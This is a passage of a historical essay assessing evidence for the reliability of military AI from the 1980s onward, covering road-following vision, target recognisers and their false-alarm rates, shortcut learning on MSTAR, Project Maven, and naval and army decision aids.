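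The engineers soon replaced this with a simpler, much faster flat-earth model, which assumes that all the visible road lies in the same plane as the ground under the vehicle. It could locate any point from a single pixel and was accurate enough for the test track at the speeds reached in 1985 and 1986.

The flat-earth model depends heavily on the angle of the camera. The camera was fixed to the vehicle's body, which rocked on its undercarriage when the vehicle went up or down a slope. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the ground and the software calculates that the line of sight to a point on the road slopes down at 10 degrees. On flat ground, that point is 17 metres away. If the body has rocked back by 2 degrees, the true angle is 8 degrees and the point is 21 metres away.

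The software would place this point about a fifth too close and calculate a 6-metre road as about 4.8 metres wide. Nearer the vehicle, at an apparent angle of 20 degrees, the error would be only about a tenth. The road would therefore seem to narrow with distance, although its edges were parallel. The engineers planned to add sensors to measure the angle between the body and the undercarriage.

Those sensors would not solve the problem of hills ahead. If the road rises, its surface appears higher in the picture than flat ground would, so the flat-earth model places it too far away and makes it too wide. A dip has the opposite effect. In both cases, the software could find every edge correctly and still get the road's shape wrong.

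To handle hills, the engineers developed a "hill-and-dale" model, which assumes that the road has a constant width. It first uses the flat-earth calculation to measure the width close to the vehicle. For each pair of points farther away, it then raises or lowers the estimated height of the ground until the road has the same width. In tests on straight or slightly curved roads, the model gave more accurate results over hills, provided the software had labelled the road correctly.

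The new assumption made the calculation much more sensitive to mistakes in colour. If the software counted a little shaded dirt as road, the road looked too wide and the model calculated an uphill slope. If mud hid one edge, the road looked too narrow and the model calculated a downhill slope. The flat-earth model did not turn errors in width into errors in slope, so the model that was more realistic for hills also depended more on good lighting and a clean road.

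Bends and junctions caused further trouble. Bends are often banked, or sloped sideways, but the hill-and-dale model could not represent this. It always placed the lower edge of a banked road too high and the upper edge too low. The model also had to match each point on the left edge with the correct point on the right, which is harder on a bend. At a junction, the road's width is not constant. Daniel DeMenthon of the University of Maryland proposed a "zero-bank" model that added constraints to improve the matching, but it assumes the road is not banked.

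### Carnegie Mellon's alternatives

Carnegie Mellon's researchers had the same problems with their own vehicles, first the six-wheeled Terregator robot and then the Navlab van. Their early road-finding software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. A trunk has two nearly parallel edges and can be as grey as asphalt, so a program that searches for either edges or colour can confuse the two. Most people recognise a tree from the rest of the scene, which these programs did not interpret.

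One of the university's solutions was SCARF (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following), by Jill Crisman and Charles Thorpe. It used several typical colours each for the road and its surroundings, so sunlit and shaded pavement didn't have to match the same colour. It matched each pixel to the best-fitting of these colours, then compared many possible road positions and chose the one that agreed with the most pixels in the whole image.

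This last step fixed a weakness in the ALV's software, which traced the boundary of whatever area it had labelled as road. If it mislabelled a patch of shaded dirt next to the pavement, the dirt became part of the outline. SCARF looked for a simple road shape that best matched the whole picture, so a few mislabelled patches could not easily change the result. But the method worked only if the real road resembled one of the shapes the program was searching for.

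After each picture, SCARF updated its typical colours from the areas it had just labelled as road and background. This let it follow gradual changes in the pavement and the light. But like power windowing, it relied on its own earlier results, so if it put the road in the wrong place, it could learn the colour of grass as a road colour.

In a 1988 paper on Navlab, Thorpe, Martial Hebert and their colleagues described where this approach to colour still failed. Leaves or snow could make the road and its surroundings look the same, which is a hard problem for any program that relies on colour. The sun could come out from behind a cloud between two pictures and change all the colours too quickly for the program to adapt. In very bright sun, the colour could also be lost in both the brightest and darkest areas, mainly because of the camera's limits.

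Dean Pomerleau, also at Carnegie Mellon, took a different approach with ALVINN. This was a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. It took in a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and produced a steering direction. Nobody had to specify the road's colour or the ground's shape, so ALVINN avoided the fixed assumptions behind Red minus Blue and the flat-earth model.

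Pomerleau's first version, published in 1989, also used a laser range finder and learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It then drove Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at about half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. This tested whether training in simulation worked on a real road, but only on one short path in one kind of weather.

By 1991 ALVINN could learn a new road from about five minutes of a person's driving. But a good driver rarely leaves the centre of the lane, so the network had no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each picture in software to show what the camera would have recorded from other positions, and calculated the correct steering for each one. He also kept a varied set of earlier pictures in the training data, because training on a long straight stretch could otherwise erase what the network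 had learned about turning.

The result was much easier to adapt than Red minus Blue, but it was still limited by its training examples. A network trained on one type of road often could not drive on another, so Pomerleau trained separate networks for different roads. A network could also learn to depend on something other than the road. Pomerleau later told *Nature* that during a 1991 test drive, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. He eventually worked out that the network had been using roadside grass as a guide, and the bridge had no grass.

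The ALV's engineers could trace a bad result to a score, a threshold or an assumption about the ground. ALVINN's reliance on grass was much harder to find because nobody had written it into the program. Learning from examples removed the need to predict every useful feature of a road, but someone still had to make sure the examples included enough different places.

### How often the road vision failed

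The engineers' explanations of what went wrong are fairly strong evidence, because they could examine the original picture, the labelled pixels and the calculated road after a failed test, and because they were reporting weaknesses in their own system. Turk and colleagues considered the analysis of a failed test "often much more informative than a success".

They did not publish failure rates for the four conditions, so it is impossible to tell whether low sun stopped the vehicle on most evenings or only occasionally, or whether shadows caused more failures than dirt. The successful 4.5 km run in June 1986 shows that the method could cope with some variation.

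That run also shows how reliable the software needed to be. At up to 10 km/h and about two seconds per picture, the vehicle would have processed at least 800 pictures. If each picture had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious error that escaped the checks, and the errors were independent, more than half of such runs would contain at least one. In practice, errors would tend to cluster, because a shaded stretch of road affects many pictures in a row. Measuring a useful failure rate would therefore require many separate runs, with the time of day, weather and state of the road recorded for each.

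## How target recognisers performed in tests with clutter

Engineers could measure a target recogniser's errors much more easily than the ALV's because they could test recognisers on recorded images. They ran the same images through several programs, compared the results with the vehicles' known positions, and repeated the test after every change. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, the better recognisers found most of the vehicles but also reported many trees, rocks and buildings as vehicles.

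### Why recognisers let clutter through

A recogniser usually works in stages, because a computer cannot analyse every part of a large image in detail. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes a system in which a simple program scans the whole image and discards most of it, and slower programs then examine what remains more closely. The later programs cannot recover a vehicle that the first has discarded, so engineers set the first to keep anything that might be a target.

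Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, explain how this worked in a system that they helped build at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The first stage, the detector, compares the brightness of each one-metre cell in a radar image with 80 cells arranged around it. It leaves a gap between the two, so that a vehicle does not count as part of its own background. It then calculates a score:

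score = (brightness of the cell - average brightness of the surroundings) / standard deviation of the surroundings

The standard deviation measures how much the surroundings vary. If the score is above a threshold, the detector marks the cell as a possible target.

A lower threshold catches more vehicles but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the surroundings have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a vehicle under camouflage netting has a brightness of 180. Its score is 4, so a detector would miss it with a threshold of 5 and catch it with a threshold of 3. But a square kilometre contains a million cells, and if the background followed a bell curve, about 1,350 of them would pass a threshold of 3 by chance, compared with fewer than one at a threshold of 5.

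Novak and his co-authors point out that the background in detailed radar images of real ground usually does not follow a bell curve, so the same threshold can produce different numbers of false alarms in different places.

The second stage, the discriminator, is meant to remove natural clutter. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until it fits the bright area, then measures the texture. Metal vehicles tend to reflect much of the radar energy from a few very bright points, which vary sharply in brightness and lie close together. The program measures how close together they are by counting the two-by-two boxes needed to cover the 50 brightest pixels. In one image, a tree needed 41 boxes because its bright pixels were scattered, while the roof of a house needed only 21. This helps the program tell trees from tanks but is much less useful for houses, and most buildings and bridges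 pass this stage.

The last stage, the classifier, compares each remaining object with stored radar images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. The system has 72 images of each, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. If no stored image matches well enough, the classifier labels the object as clutter. Otherwise, it gives the object the label of the best match.

### Good results from small collections of images

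Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, found that target recognisers had been only partly successful in practice and had produced many false alarms. Developers had reported good classification results, but they had tested their programs on very few images and made no allowance for an enemy's countermeasures.

Bhanu wrote mainly about infrared cameras, and several of his reasons concern what they record. The same vehicle can look different from one day to the next, because its heat pattern depends on the weather and how recently it has run. One ship in his examples was partly hot and partly cold, so a program that looked for a single bright shape would have found only part of it. Other objects can have the same outline as a target, and smoke, dust or terrain can hide part of a real one. Programs also made little use of information such as the distance to an object, which they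 could have used to check whether it was the right size for a tank.

Bhanu's remaining reason was the small number of images. One comparison of methods for separating targets from their backgrounds used 51 infrared pictures, each 128 by 128 pixels. He recommended 10 to 200 examples for each combination of vehicle type, viewing angle and scenario. Five vehicle types, eight viewing angles and 20 scenarios would require 8,000 to 160,000 examples. He wanted the scenarios to include different terrain and weather, decoys, burning objects, and vehicles that were cold or partly hidden.

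A program tested on a small collection of pictures is easy to overestimate, because its developers can keep adjusting it until it handles all of them. Bhanu's diagnosis was a specialist's judgement of other people's work, not a measurement. Lincoln Laboratory and the Army later published figures that let readers check much of what he wrote.

### The Lincoln Laboratory radar test

Novak's team tested their system on radar images of 177 uncamouflaged vehicles, 162 vehicles under radar camouflage, and 5 square kilometres of ground without targets (clutter). They designed the system using the uncamouflaged vehicles and adjusted its thresholds until it detected all of them. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested the system on the camouflaged vehicles and the clutter.

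| After this stage | False alarms per square km | Uncamouflaged vehicles detected | Camouflaged vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The later stages cut the false-alarm density by a factor of 100 and reduced the share of camouflaged vehicles detected by only 12 percentage points. This improvement explains why engineers could use a low threshold at the start. But the 100% figures show only that the system could recognise the vehicles it was trained on.

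The figures for camouflaged vehicles are better evidence. The system correctly identified the type of 85% of the camouflaged vehicles it accepted as targets, so it found and correctly identified about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles.

The result also depended on the radar. The main test combined three polarisations, each a pairing of the directions in which the radar's waves vibrate when sent and when received. With only one polarisation and the same false-alarm density, the system detected 24% of the camouflaged vehicles instead of 70%. The same software could not have been expected to match the published performance on an aircraft with a simpler radar.

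Novak and colleagues presented the test on camouflaged vehicles as a demonstration of robustness. It does show some robustness to camouflage, but the radar was always 7 kilometres away and pointed down at 22.5 degrees, so the test did not measure how the system would perform at other angles. The team acknowledged that a vehicle's appearance changes with the angle, and that storing images for every possible view would take too much computing.

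Moving parts make this problem worse, because a tank's turret can point in any direction. If engineers kept the 72 rotations and added five downward angles and 12 turret positions, they would need 4,320 stored images for each type of tank, before allowing for damage, open hatches or extra equipment.

### Illustration: 20 vehicles in 1,000 square kilometres

Suppose an aircraft searches 1,000 square kilometres that contain 20 enemy vehicles. Its recogniser detects 90% of vehicles and produces one false alarm per square kilometre. It correctly reports 18 vehicles and wrongly reports 1,000 other objects, so less than 2% of its alarms are real.

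If engineers cut the false-alarm density by a factor of 100 without losing any detections, the number of false alarms falls from 1,000 to 10, and 18 of the remaining 28 alarms, or 64%, are real. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alarm would then need 14 minutes to check them all, instead of about eight and a half hours.

The first list is so poor because vehicles are rare in a large area. The same program could look very accurate in a laboratory test where half the pictures contained a vehicle.

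At the Lincoln Laboratory system's final rates, a search for 20 camouflaged vehicles in the same area would produce 14 correct detections and 300 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real. Even after the hundredfold improvement, an analyst would have to check every alarm.

In the 1990s DARPA was preparing for an unmanned aircraft whose radar could cover about 140,000 square kilometres a day. At 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre, that would produce 42,000 false alarms a day. The aircraft's images would also be less detailed than Lincoln Laboratory's, which would probably make the problem worse. DARPA funded a system in which recognition software marked possible targets and analysts confirmed what they were.

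### Illustration: no false alarms in 5 square kilometres

A test area can also be too small to measure a low false-alarm density. Suppose a recogniser produces no false alarms in 5 square kilometres. If false alarms occur independently and the true density is *d* per square kilometre, the chance of seeing none is e^(-5*d*), which is 5% when *d* is 0.6. The test therefore rules out densities above 0.6 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A recogniser with a density of 0.6 would produce about 600 false alarms in the 1,000 square kilometres of the previous example.

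The Lincoln Laboratory test had the same limitation. A density of 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre over 5 square kilometres amounts to one or two false alarms. In the study, the classifier accepted 14% of the clutter objects that reached it, which would be about two out of 15. With two false alarms, the true density could be up to about 1.3 per square kilometre at the same level of confidence.

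The initial density of 30 is more reliable because it comes from about 150 false alarms. The later stages therefore clearly removed most of the clutter, but they may not have removed 99% of it. Clutter also tends to cluster, since one village can contain dozens of metal roofs, so a small area is even less representative.

The improved recogniser in the previous example produced no more than 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre. To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser meets that limit, engineers would need to test it over about 300 square kilometres without a single false alarm. The test area would also need to include every kind of terrain where they expected to use the recogniser.

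### The Army's tests of more than 75 recognisers

The Army tested far more systems than Lincoln Laboratory did. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed results from more than 75 recognisers that the Army had evaluated since the early 1980s. Most of its authors worked at the Army laboratory that ran the tests, so the results did not come from the companies selling the systems.

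The recognisers of the early 1980s looked for objects that contrasted with their surroundings, traced their edges and measured features such as height, length and perimeter. They detected no more than 70% of vehicles in low clutter, and did little better than guessing at distinguishing between tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks. They produced so many false alarms that the Army used images without clutter for its 1984 and 1986 tests.

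The Army said this happened because developers had chosen the features by intuition. They had no theory of which features would distinguish a vehicle from its background, so they measured whatever seemed promising and set thresholds from their training images. Performance dropped significantly when the targets or the environment differed from those images. This is close to what Bhanu had described and fits the definition of brittleness.

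From the late 1980s, developers increasingly built recognisers that compared objects with stored images or models of vehicles. Detection rose to about 80% in low to medium clutter, and recognition improved even more, but there were still many false alarms.

Clare Walters, one of the review's authors, also gave the same images to people and to recognisers. The clutter was fairly low, and the people had to name each object even if they were unsure. The average results were:

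| Measure | Recognisers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct type, three choices | 71% | 66% |
| Correct type, eight choices | 29% | 59% |

The recognisers found as many vehicles as the people did but produced 35 times as many false alarms. Even the recogniser with the fewest false alarms had almost four times as many as the person with the most. In a view three degrees wide and two degrees high, which covers about 52 by 35 metres at a distance of a kilometre, the average recogniser would mark about 49 false targets, compared with one or two for a person.

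The number of vehicle types also made a large difference. With eight choices, the recognisers correctly labelled only 17% of M60 tanks, while people got 77% right. The recognisers mistook M60s for the M163, an anti-aircraft vehicle, more often than they labelled them correctly. A company that tested its system on three types could report results as good as a person's, although the system would do much worse against the mixture of vehicles in a real army.

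### What the Army could not measure

Many of the Army's tests used a 1:400 scale model landscape. Technicians painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand to match how they would look to an infrared camera, then filmed them with a television camera and swapped black and white. The Army could test a new recogniser on exactly the same scene years later, so the tests are good evidence that recognisers improved. Ratches and colleagues reported that recognisers performed about the same on real images of equivalent scenes.

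Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, reported that recognisers detected similar proportions of vehicles in simulated and real images but had very different false-alarm rates. He suspected that the simulations did not reproduce the confusing parts of real backgrounds or the noise of real sensors. The difference in false alarms gives some reason for caution about tests that use artificial scenery.

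The Army also had no objective way to measure clutter, so trained observers rated it as low, medium or high in each scene. In one test, heavier clutter reduced the highest achievable detection rate by up to 40%, and sharper images did not always help. In high clutter, the extra detail could make it harder for the program to find the boundary between the vehicle and the background.

Clutter depends on what the recogniser is looking for, which is part of the difficulty. Ratches and his co-authors gave the example of an American desert seen in infrared. The clutter is high for a program searching for people, because cacti look like people, but very low for one searching for vehicles. A general measure of how busy the picture is would miss this difference.

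Without a measure of clutter, the Army could not use a recogniser's good results in one set of scenes to calculate how the recogniser would perform elsewhere, such as in a forest in another country. The Army had to collect images there and test the recogniser again.

### How a useful clue failed in woodland

Kolodzy, in *Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation* (1993), describes a detection method that depended on the terrain. His team at Lincoln Laboratory used a laser to measure the distance to each point in a scene. Open ground stretches away from the sensor, so its points lie at many different distances, while many points on the upright side of a truck lie at nearly the same distance. The software counted the points at each distance and marked the places where the counts were high.

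The method relied on vehicles being upright, which distinguished them from their surroundings only where nothing else was tall. It worked well in open country but produced many false alarms in woods, because trees are upright too.

One team added an infrared camera and looked for objects that were both upright and warm. In a scene at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, the three strongest signals came from three parked trucks. But the trucks' engines were off and all their heat came from the sun, so the method might have failed at night. In another of the team's images, a tank was colder than the ground around it, so a program that required targets to be warm would have missed it.

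Combining sensors did help in other tests. According to the Army's review, adding a radar or a laser to an infrared camera cut false alarms almost tenfold in a desert. The second sensor gave the software different information about each object, and less clutter resembled a vehicle in both sensors' data than in the camera's alone.

Performance in clutter had not changed much by 2011. Ratches judged that recognisers which helped a human operator were useful in low clutter but produced an unacceptable number of false alarms in medium and high clutter. He warned that soldiers might turn them off, and that firing at a false target would reveal the soldiers' position. He also saw a strong reason to continue the work, because a person with a recogniser could find targets about ten times faster than a person alone. The benefit therefore depended on having few enough false alarms for the operator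 to check.

### What SCORPIUS and ADRIES achieved

Strategic Computing's own image programmes tried to reduce errors by using more knowledge about the scene. SCORPIUS, the system for interpreting reconnaissance images, ran from 1985 to September 1990. *SCORPIUS* (Onishi, 1991) reports that the programme finished successfully and demonstrated that computers could extract intelligence from aerial images automatically. *Computer vision systems* (Bohling and O'Connor, 1991) claims only that SCORPIUS demonstrated the concept of using stored models to help analysts keep up with the growing supply of images.

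Such a demonstration, like the ALV's road runs, is weak evidence of reliability. A detection rate and a false-alarm density would be much better evidence.

ADRIES searched radar images for whole military units. Each hypothesis was that a certain type of force was in a certain formation at a particular place and time. The hypotheses formed a hierarchy like an army's, in which battalions contain companies and companies contain vehicles. If several possible vehicles were spaced like a company, the program could raise its estimate of the probability that each one was real.

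In the first illustration, 18 alarms were real and 1,000 were false. If some of these alarms form a pattern that is 20 times more common among real vehicles than among false alarms, the odds that each alarm in the pattern is real rise from 18:1,000 to 360:1,000. The chance that each one is real therefore rises from less than 2% to 26%.

But this works only if the enemy arranges its vehicles as the program expects. A commander can remove the pattern by scattering the vehicles among farm buildings, much as the aircraft in DARPA's founding plan defeated the radar by splitting up.

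ADRIES led to another system for Army intelligence staff, the Imagery Exploitation System, which labelled units of company size or larger. Levitt, Winter and colleagues describe in *Bayesian inference-based fusion of radar imagery, military forces and tactical terrain models* how the system combined radar images with models of terrain and military formations. It listed possible interpretations ranked by probability, which was more useful than a single answer because an analyst could see the alternatives. But the ranking is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate, and they need testing on forces whose positions are known.

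ADRIES produced a method that later developers continued to use, and SCORPIUS produced a demonstration, but neither is evidence that the systems could recognise targets accurately in unfamiliar places.

### MSTAR and extended operating conditions

According to Dudgeon and Lacoss, government laboratories were developing shared data sets by 1993 to compare recognisers fairly. The best known is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), from a programme that DARPA and the Air Force ran in the second half of the 1990s. Sandia National Laboratories flew a radar over parked military vehicles, and the Air Force publicly released thousands of the images, which researchers still use.

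The usual test has ten types of vehicle. A program learns from radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then has to identify vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Researchers call this test "standard operating conditions" because so little changes between training and testing.

Extended operating conditions are test conditions chosen to differ from those in the training data. The radar might point down at 30 or 45 degrees, or the target might be another version of a vehicle, one with a turned turret, or one with extra equipment. These conditions were a direct response to weaknesses in earlier tests, where recognisers did well on familiar images but poorly on new targets. Researchers can also change one condition at a time to find out which change causes the errors.

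The viewing angle matters partly because it changes the length of a vehicle's radar shadow, the dark area behind it that the radar cannot reach. A vehicle 2.5 metres high has a shadow about 8 metres long when the radar points down at 17 degrees, and about 9 metres long at 15 degrees. The shadow is 4.3 metres long at 30 degrees and 2.5 metres at 45 degrees. Changing the angle also exposes different surfaces of the vehicle to the radar, which changes the pattern of bright points.

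Modern neural networks do very well on the standard test. In 2016 Sizhe Chen, Haipeng Wang and their colleagues at Fudan University reported 99.1% accuracy on its ten vehicle types. Accuracy was 96.1% with the radar at 30 degrees, but that test was easier in one respect because it had only four vehicle types.

These percentages are not comparable with the Lincoln Laboratory or Army results. Each standard MSTAR image is a small picture with a vehicle in the centre, so the program does not have to search for it. A network could score 99% on these images and still produce hundreds of false alarms over open country. MSTAR includes separate images of ground without targets, but many published comparisons do not use them.

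### Networks that learned from the background

Boone, Constantikes and colleagues trained a neural network to identify ships from their radar profiles (*New Directions in Missile Guidance*, 1990). They found that it handled noise and changes in viewing angle better when given five measurements of each profile's shape, such as its length and number of peaks, instead of measurements of its frequencies.

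A network that works directly from an image can use anything in the picture, including the ground around the vehicle. This was easy with MSTAR because the radar recorded many of the vehicle types at their own fixed locations, and the training and test images of a type often showed the same patch of ground from almost the same angle. In 2005 the German radar researchers Rolf Schumacher and Joachim Schiller warned that the background could help a program identify the vehicle.

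Weijie Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology measured the effect of clutter in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023). They divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter, then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a result among several contributors. They calculated each region's share by adding it to different combinations of the other regions and averaging the change in the network's output.

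The networks used the clutter, as well as the vehicle and its shadow, to classify images. The clutter's contribution varied between types of network. The researchers traced this contribution to similarities between the training and test images in the texture of the ground and in how much brighter the vehicles were than the ground.

This means that part of the networks' accuracy, though not necessarily all of it, came from information about the ground that would be useless or even misleading if the same vehicle moved to another field. The standard test cannot reveal the problem, because a network that has learned to recognise the ground gets the right answer there too. ALVINN's reliance on roadside grass was a similar mistake.

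### The story of the network that learned the weather

A famous story describes the same kind of error. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network succeeded on pictures from the original set that it had not seen before, but failed when the researchers took a new set. They eventually realised that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine instead of tanks.

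In some other versions, the network has to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. In others, it learns the time of day or the quality of the photographs.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of these versions in his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The earliest full version he found was from 1992, though he traced two related anecdotes to the 1960s. He thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference whether a network might have learned some difference between the photographs other than the tanks. If he is right, people later retold a sensible question as a real event.

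Nobody has identified the network, the photographs or a report of the failed test, so the story cannot be checked. Its versions also contradict each other, and there is no way to know which details to believe. The error it describes is plausible, and the original experiment may have existed. The story is useful for explaining the problem, but it is not evidence that an early military system failed.

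The MSTAR findings can be checked because the images are public and the researchers described their method. Anyone can remove the vehicles from the images, train a network on the remaining ground and see how often it still identifies the right vehicle type.

### Recent tests and Project Maven

Newer data sets vary the surroundings much more. In January 2025 Yongxiang Liu, Weijie Li and their colleagues released NUDT4MSTAR, a collection of more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of scene, and used it to compare 15 recognition methods in seven experiments. The collection records the scene and radar settings for each image, so researchers can train a program in some conditions and test it in others. This makes it much harder for a network to succeed by memorising one patch of ground. However, the tests still use recorded images of vehicles and places that the team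 chose.

Project Maven is a better-known example of recognition in actual use. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images and other data. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow. These figures suggest that a change in weather could still severely reduce performance, but they came from a news report and did not include a false-alarm density.

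Public information since then has mostly covered how widely the military uses Maven. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the system, and the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of the programme, said Maven had more than 20,000 users. The software may have improved a great deal since 2024, but the number of users does not measure accuracy. To judge accuracy, outsiders would need detection and false-alarm rates for different kinds of weather and terrain, and Ratches noted in 2011 that the military classifies most such data.

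## How decision aids fared in headquarters, on ships and in cockpit simulators

Decision aids are harder to score than target recognisers because a military problem seldom has one correct plan. Most of the evidence about the early aids comes from the staff who tried them and from reports of how long the work took. Such evidence can show that a program ran on real data and that people found it useful, but not that its advice was right.

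### FRESH at the Pacific Fleet headquarters

DARPA's naval battle management project soon split into one system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and another for ships at sea. DARPA planned the headquarters system as five cooperating expert systems. The earliest, FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System), monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped the staff assign them to missions. If a destroyer broke down, for example, the staff might need a replacement that was close enough, had the right equipment and could leave its current job without causing a bigger problem elsewhere.

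The Navy gave the developers an unusually realistic test room. Good Science Project says it was near the operational headquarters and received the same data. Engineers isolated the room so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians used the software there and reported problems, and the developers improved the rules and screens in response. The developers installed a first version of FRESH in June 1986 and demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy that August. Staff could question it in ordinary English through IRUS, a language program that recognised about 5,000 words, including proper names and naval terms.

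By 1987 an improved version could finish in 90 minutes tasks that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely to monitor ships in the Pacific. This is some of the best evidence that any Strategic Computing software worked outside controlled settings, because the developers did not choose the data. The program had to deal with real breakdowns and schedule changes, including ones it might not have had rules for. But this was peacetime, so no enemy was attacking the ships or the communications that the program relied on.

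A tenfold saving in time does not show that the assignments were as good as the staff's own. The Navy could have tested this by giving the same problems to staff with and without FRESH, then asking officers to judge the answers without knowing which staff had used it. If an officer needed three hours to check the program's work, the total time would rise from one and a half hours to four and a half, still less than a third of the original 15.

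Good Science Project's judgment that the naval projects were a clear success, working within five years, is fair for FRESH but too generous for the headquarters system as a whole. Work on CASES (Capabilities Assessment Expert System), which was meant to compare American and enemy forces, began only in August 1987, nearly a year late. Work on the three other programs, for simulating campaigns, drafting operation plans and evaluating strategies, had not begun. Those three would have had to account for what an enemy might do. FRESH had the easier job of dealing mainly with facts about the Navy's own ships, so its success does not show that the harder programs would have worked.

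### The Combat Action Team on the Carl Vinson

The system for ships continued research that Allen Newell and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had been doing since the 1970s. In early 1986 the Navy installed a version called the Combat Action Team on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson for testing. The Navy found it useful in fleet exercises in May, and the ship took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific later that year.

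The software could not run in real time, so it fell behind events. With a hypothetical delay of ten minutes, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h could be 150 km from where it was when the program began assessing it. A slow program can still help with plans that staff make hours ahead, which may be why the Navy found it useful. DARPA had expected parallel computers to provide the missing speed, but the battle management projects did not get them after the budget cuts of 1986.

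Secrecy was also a problem, and faster computers would not have solved it. Much of the knowledge in the system was classified, but most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers who developed it had no security clearance, and some did not want one. They had to guess what kinds of information the Navy would use and test the program on made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, where staff adjusted it and added real knowledge. The center removed everything classified before returning the program.

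This could delay the correction of a mistake. Suppose the program has a rule that recommends an alert when an enemy ship comes close enough to fire a missile.

1. The researchers design the program to store one range for each missile. They test the rule with a made-up range of 100 km, and it works.
2. The real missile has a short range when the ship guides it alone and a longer one when an aircraft helps. This is secret, so the researchers do not know that the program needs to store two numbers.
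3. The Navy's staff have to choose one. The short range causes missed alerts, and the long range causes false ones.
4. An officer at sea notices a missed alert. The program can display the rules and facts behind its conclusion, but the display includes the classified range, so nobody may show it to the researchers.
5. The center's staff describe the problem without the secret details, perhaps as "the program sometimes misses a threat". The researchers try to reproduce it with their own data, in which every missile has one range, and find nothing wrong.
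6. If they guess the cause, the Navy gets the correction in the next version, up to six months later. If they guess wrong, it has to wait for the version after that.

Secrecy therefore removed one of the main advantages of an expert system, because the people who could rewrite the program were not allowed to see the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Those with access to the rules often could not make the changes themselves.

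The Navy reduced the problem by sending its own staff to Pittsburgh for long stays. Good Science Project judges that work done on made-up data transferred to the ships well enough, and the Navy's decision to take the system to sea supports that. But made-up data would tend to hide mistakes that depended on secret facts. A six-month wait was also as long as the Carl Vinson's whole tour.

### AirLand Battle Management and the two-hour plan

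The Army's planning aid, AirLand Battle Management, had a more ambitious target than FRESH. DARPA hoped it would let the staff of an army corps, a force of several divisions, prepare a battle plan in two hours instead of three days. The planning software, FORCES, was to contain separate expert systems for corps manoeuvres, division manoeuvres and corps artillery. A related program was to help NATO plan air missions in central Europe.

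When DARPA proposed the project, it promised a plan in two hours, a 97% reduction in planning time, but this was not a test result. The reported evaluations mainly recorded users' opinions. ANALYST, an experimental program that the MITRE Corporation developed for the 9th Infantry Division at Fort Lewis, Washington, received enthusiastic reviews. Such reviews suggest that the program suited the soldiers' work, but they do not show how long a complete corps plan took or whether it would have worked against an enemy.

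The Army's enthusiasm helped AirLand Battle Management survive. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought existing AI methods could not handle larger problems, and he cut spending on expert systems research from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But he supported AirLand Battle Management, partly because the Army liked it and was due to take it over by 1990 anyway. The project's survival is therefore better evidence that the Army was satisfied than that its plans were accurate.

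The Army set up groups of specialists at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and other bases to collect the knowledge for AirLand Battle Management. Their work could not end when the software was delivered, because tactics and equipment change. A live data feed can update a program's facts, such as whether a bridge is down, but somebody has to rewrite its rules when the Army changes how it crosses rivers. The system took its name from the Army's doctrine for a war in Europe. In 1991 the Army fought in the desert instead, where many rules about terrain, movement and supply would have needed checking.

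### The Pilot's Associate in the simulator

A fighter pilot may have only seconds to act on advice, and an enemy is trying to make the advice wrong. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes how the software of that name was meant to handle these conditions. Captain Sheila Banks was the Air Force laboratory's chief engineer on the project, and Major Carl Lizza was its manager. The software had five parts, one each for assessing the outside situation, monitoring the aircraft's condition, planning the mission, planning tactics and communicating with the pilot.

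Lockheed built the version for air-to-air combat and demonstrated it in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. According to Good Science Project, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, advice needed five seconds after a missile warning would take 30 seconds. The demonstration therefore tested whether the software could give sensible advice in a prepared scenario, but not whether a pilot could use that advice in a fight.

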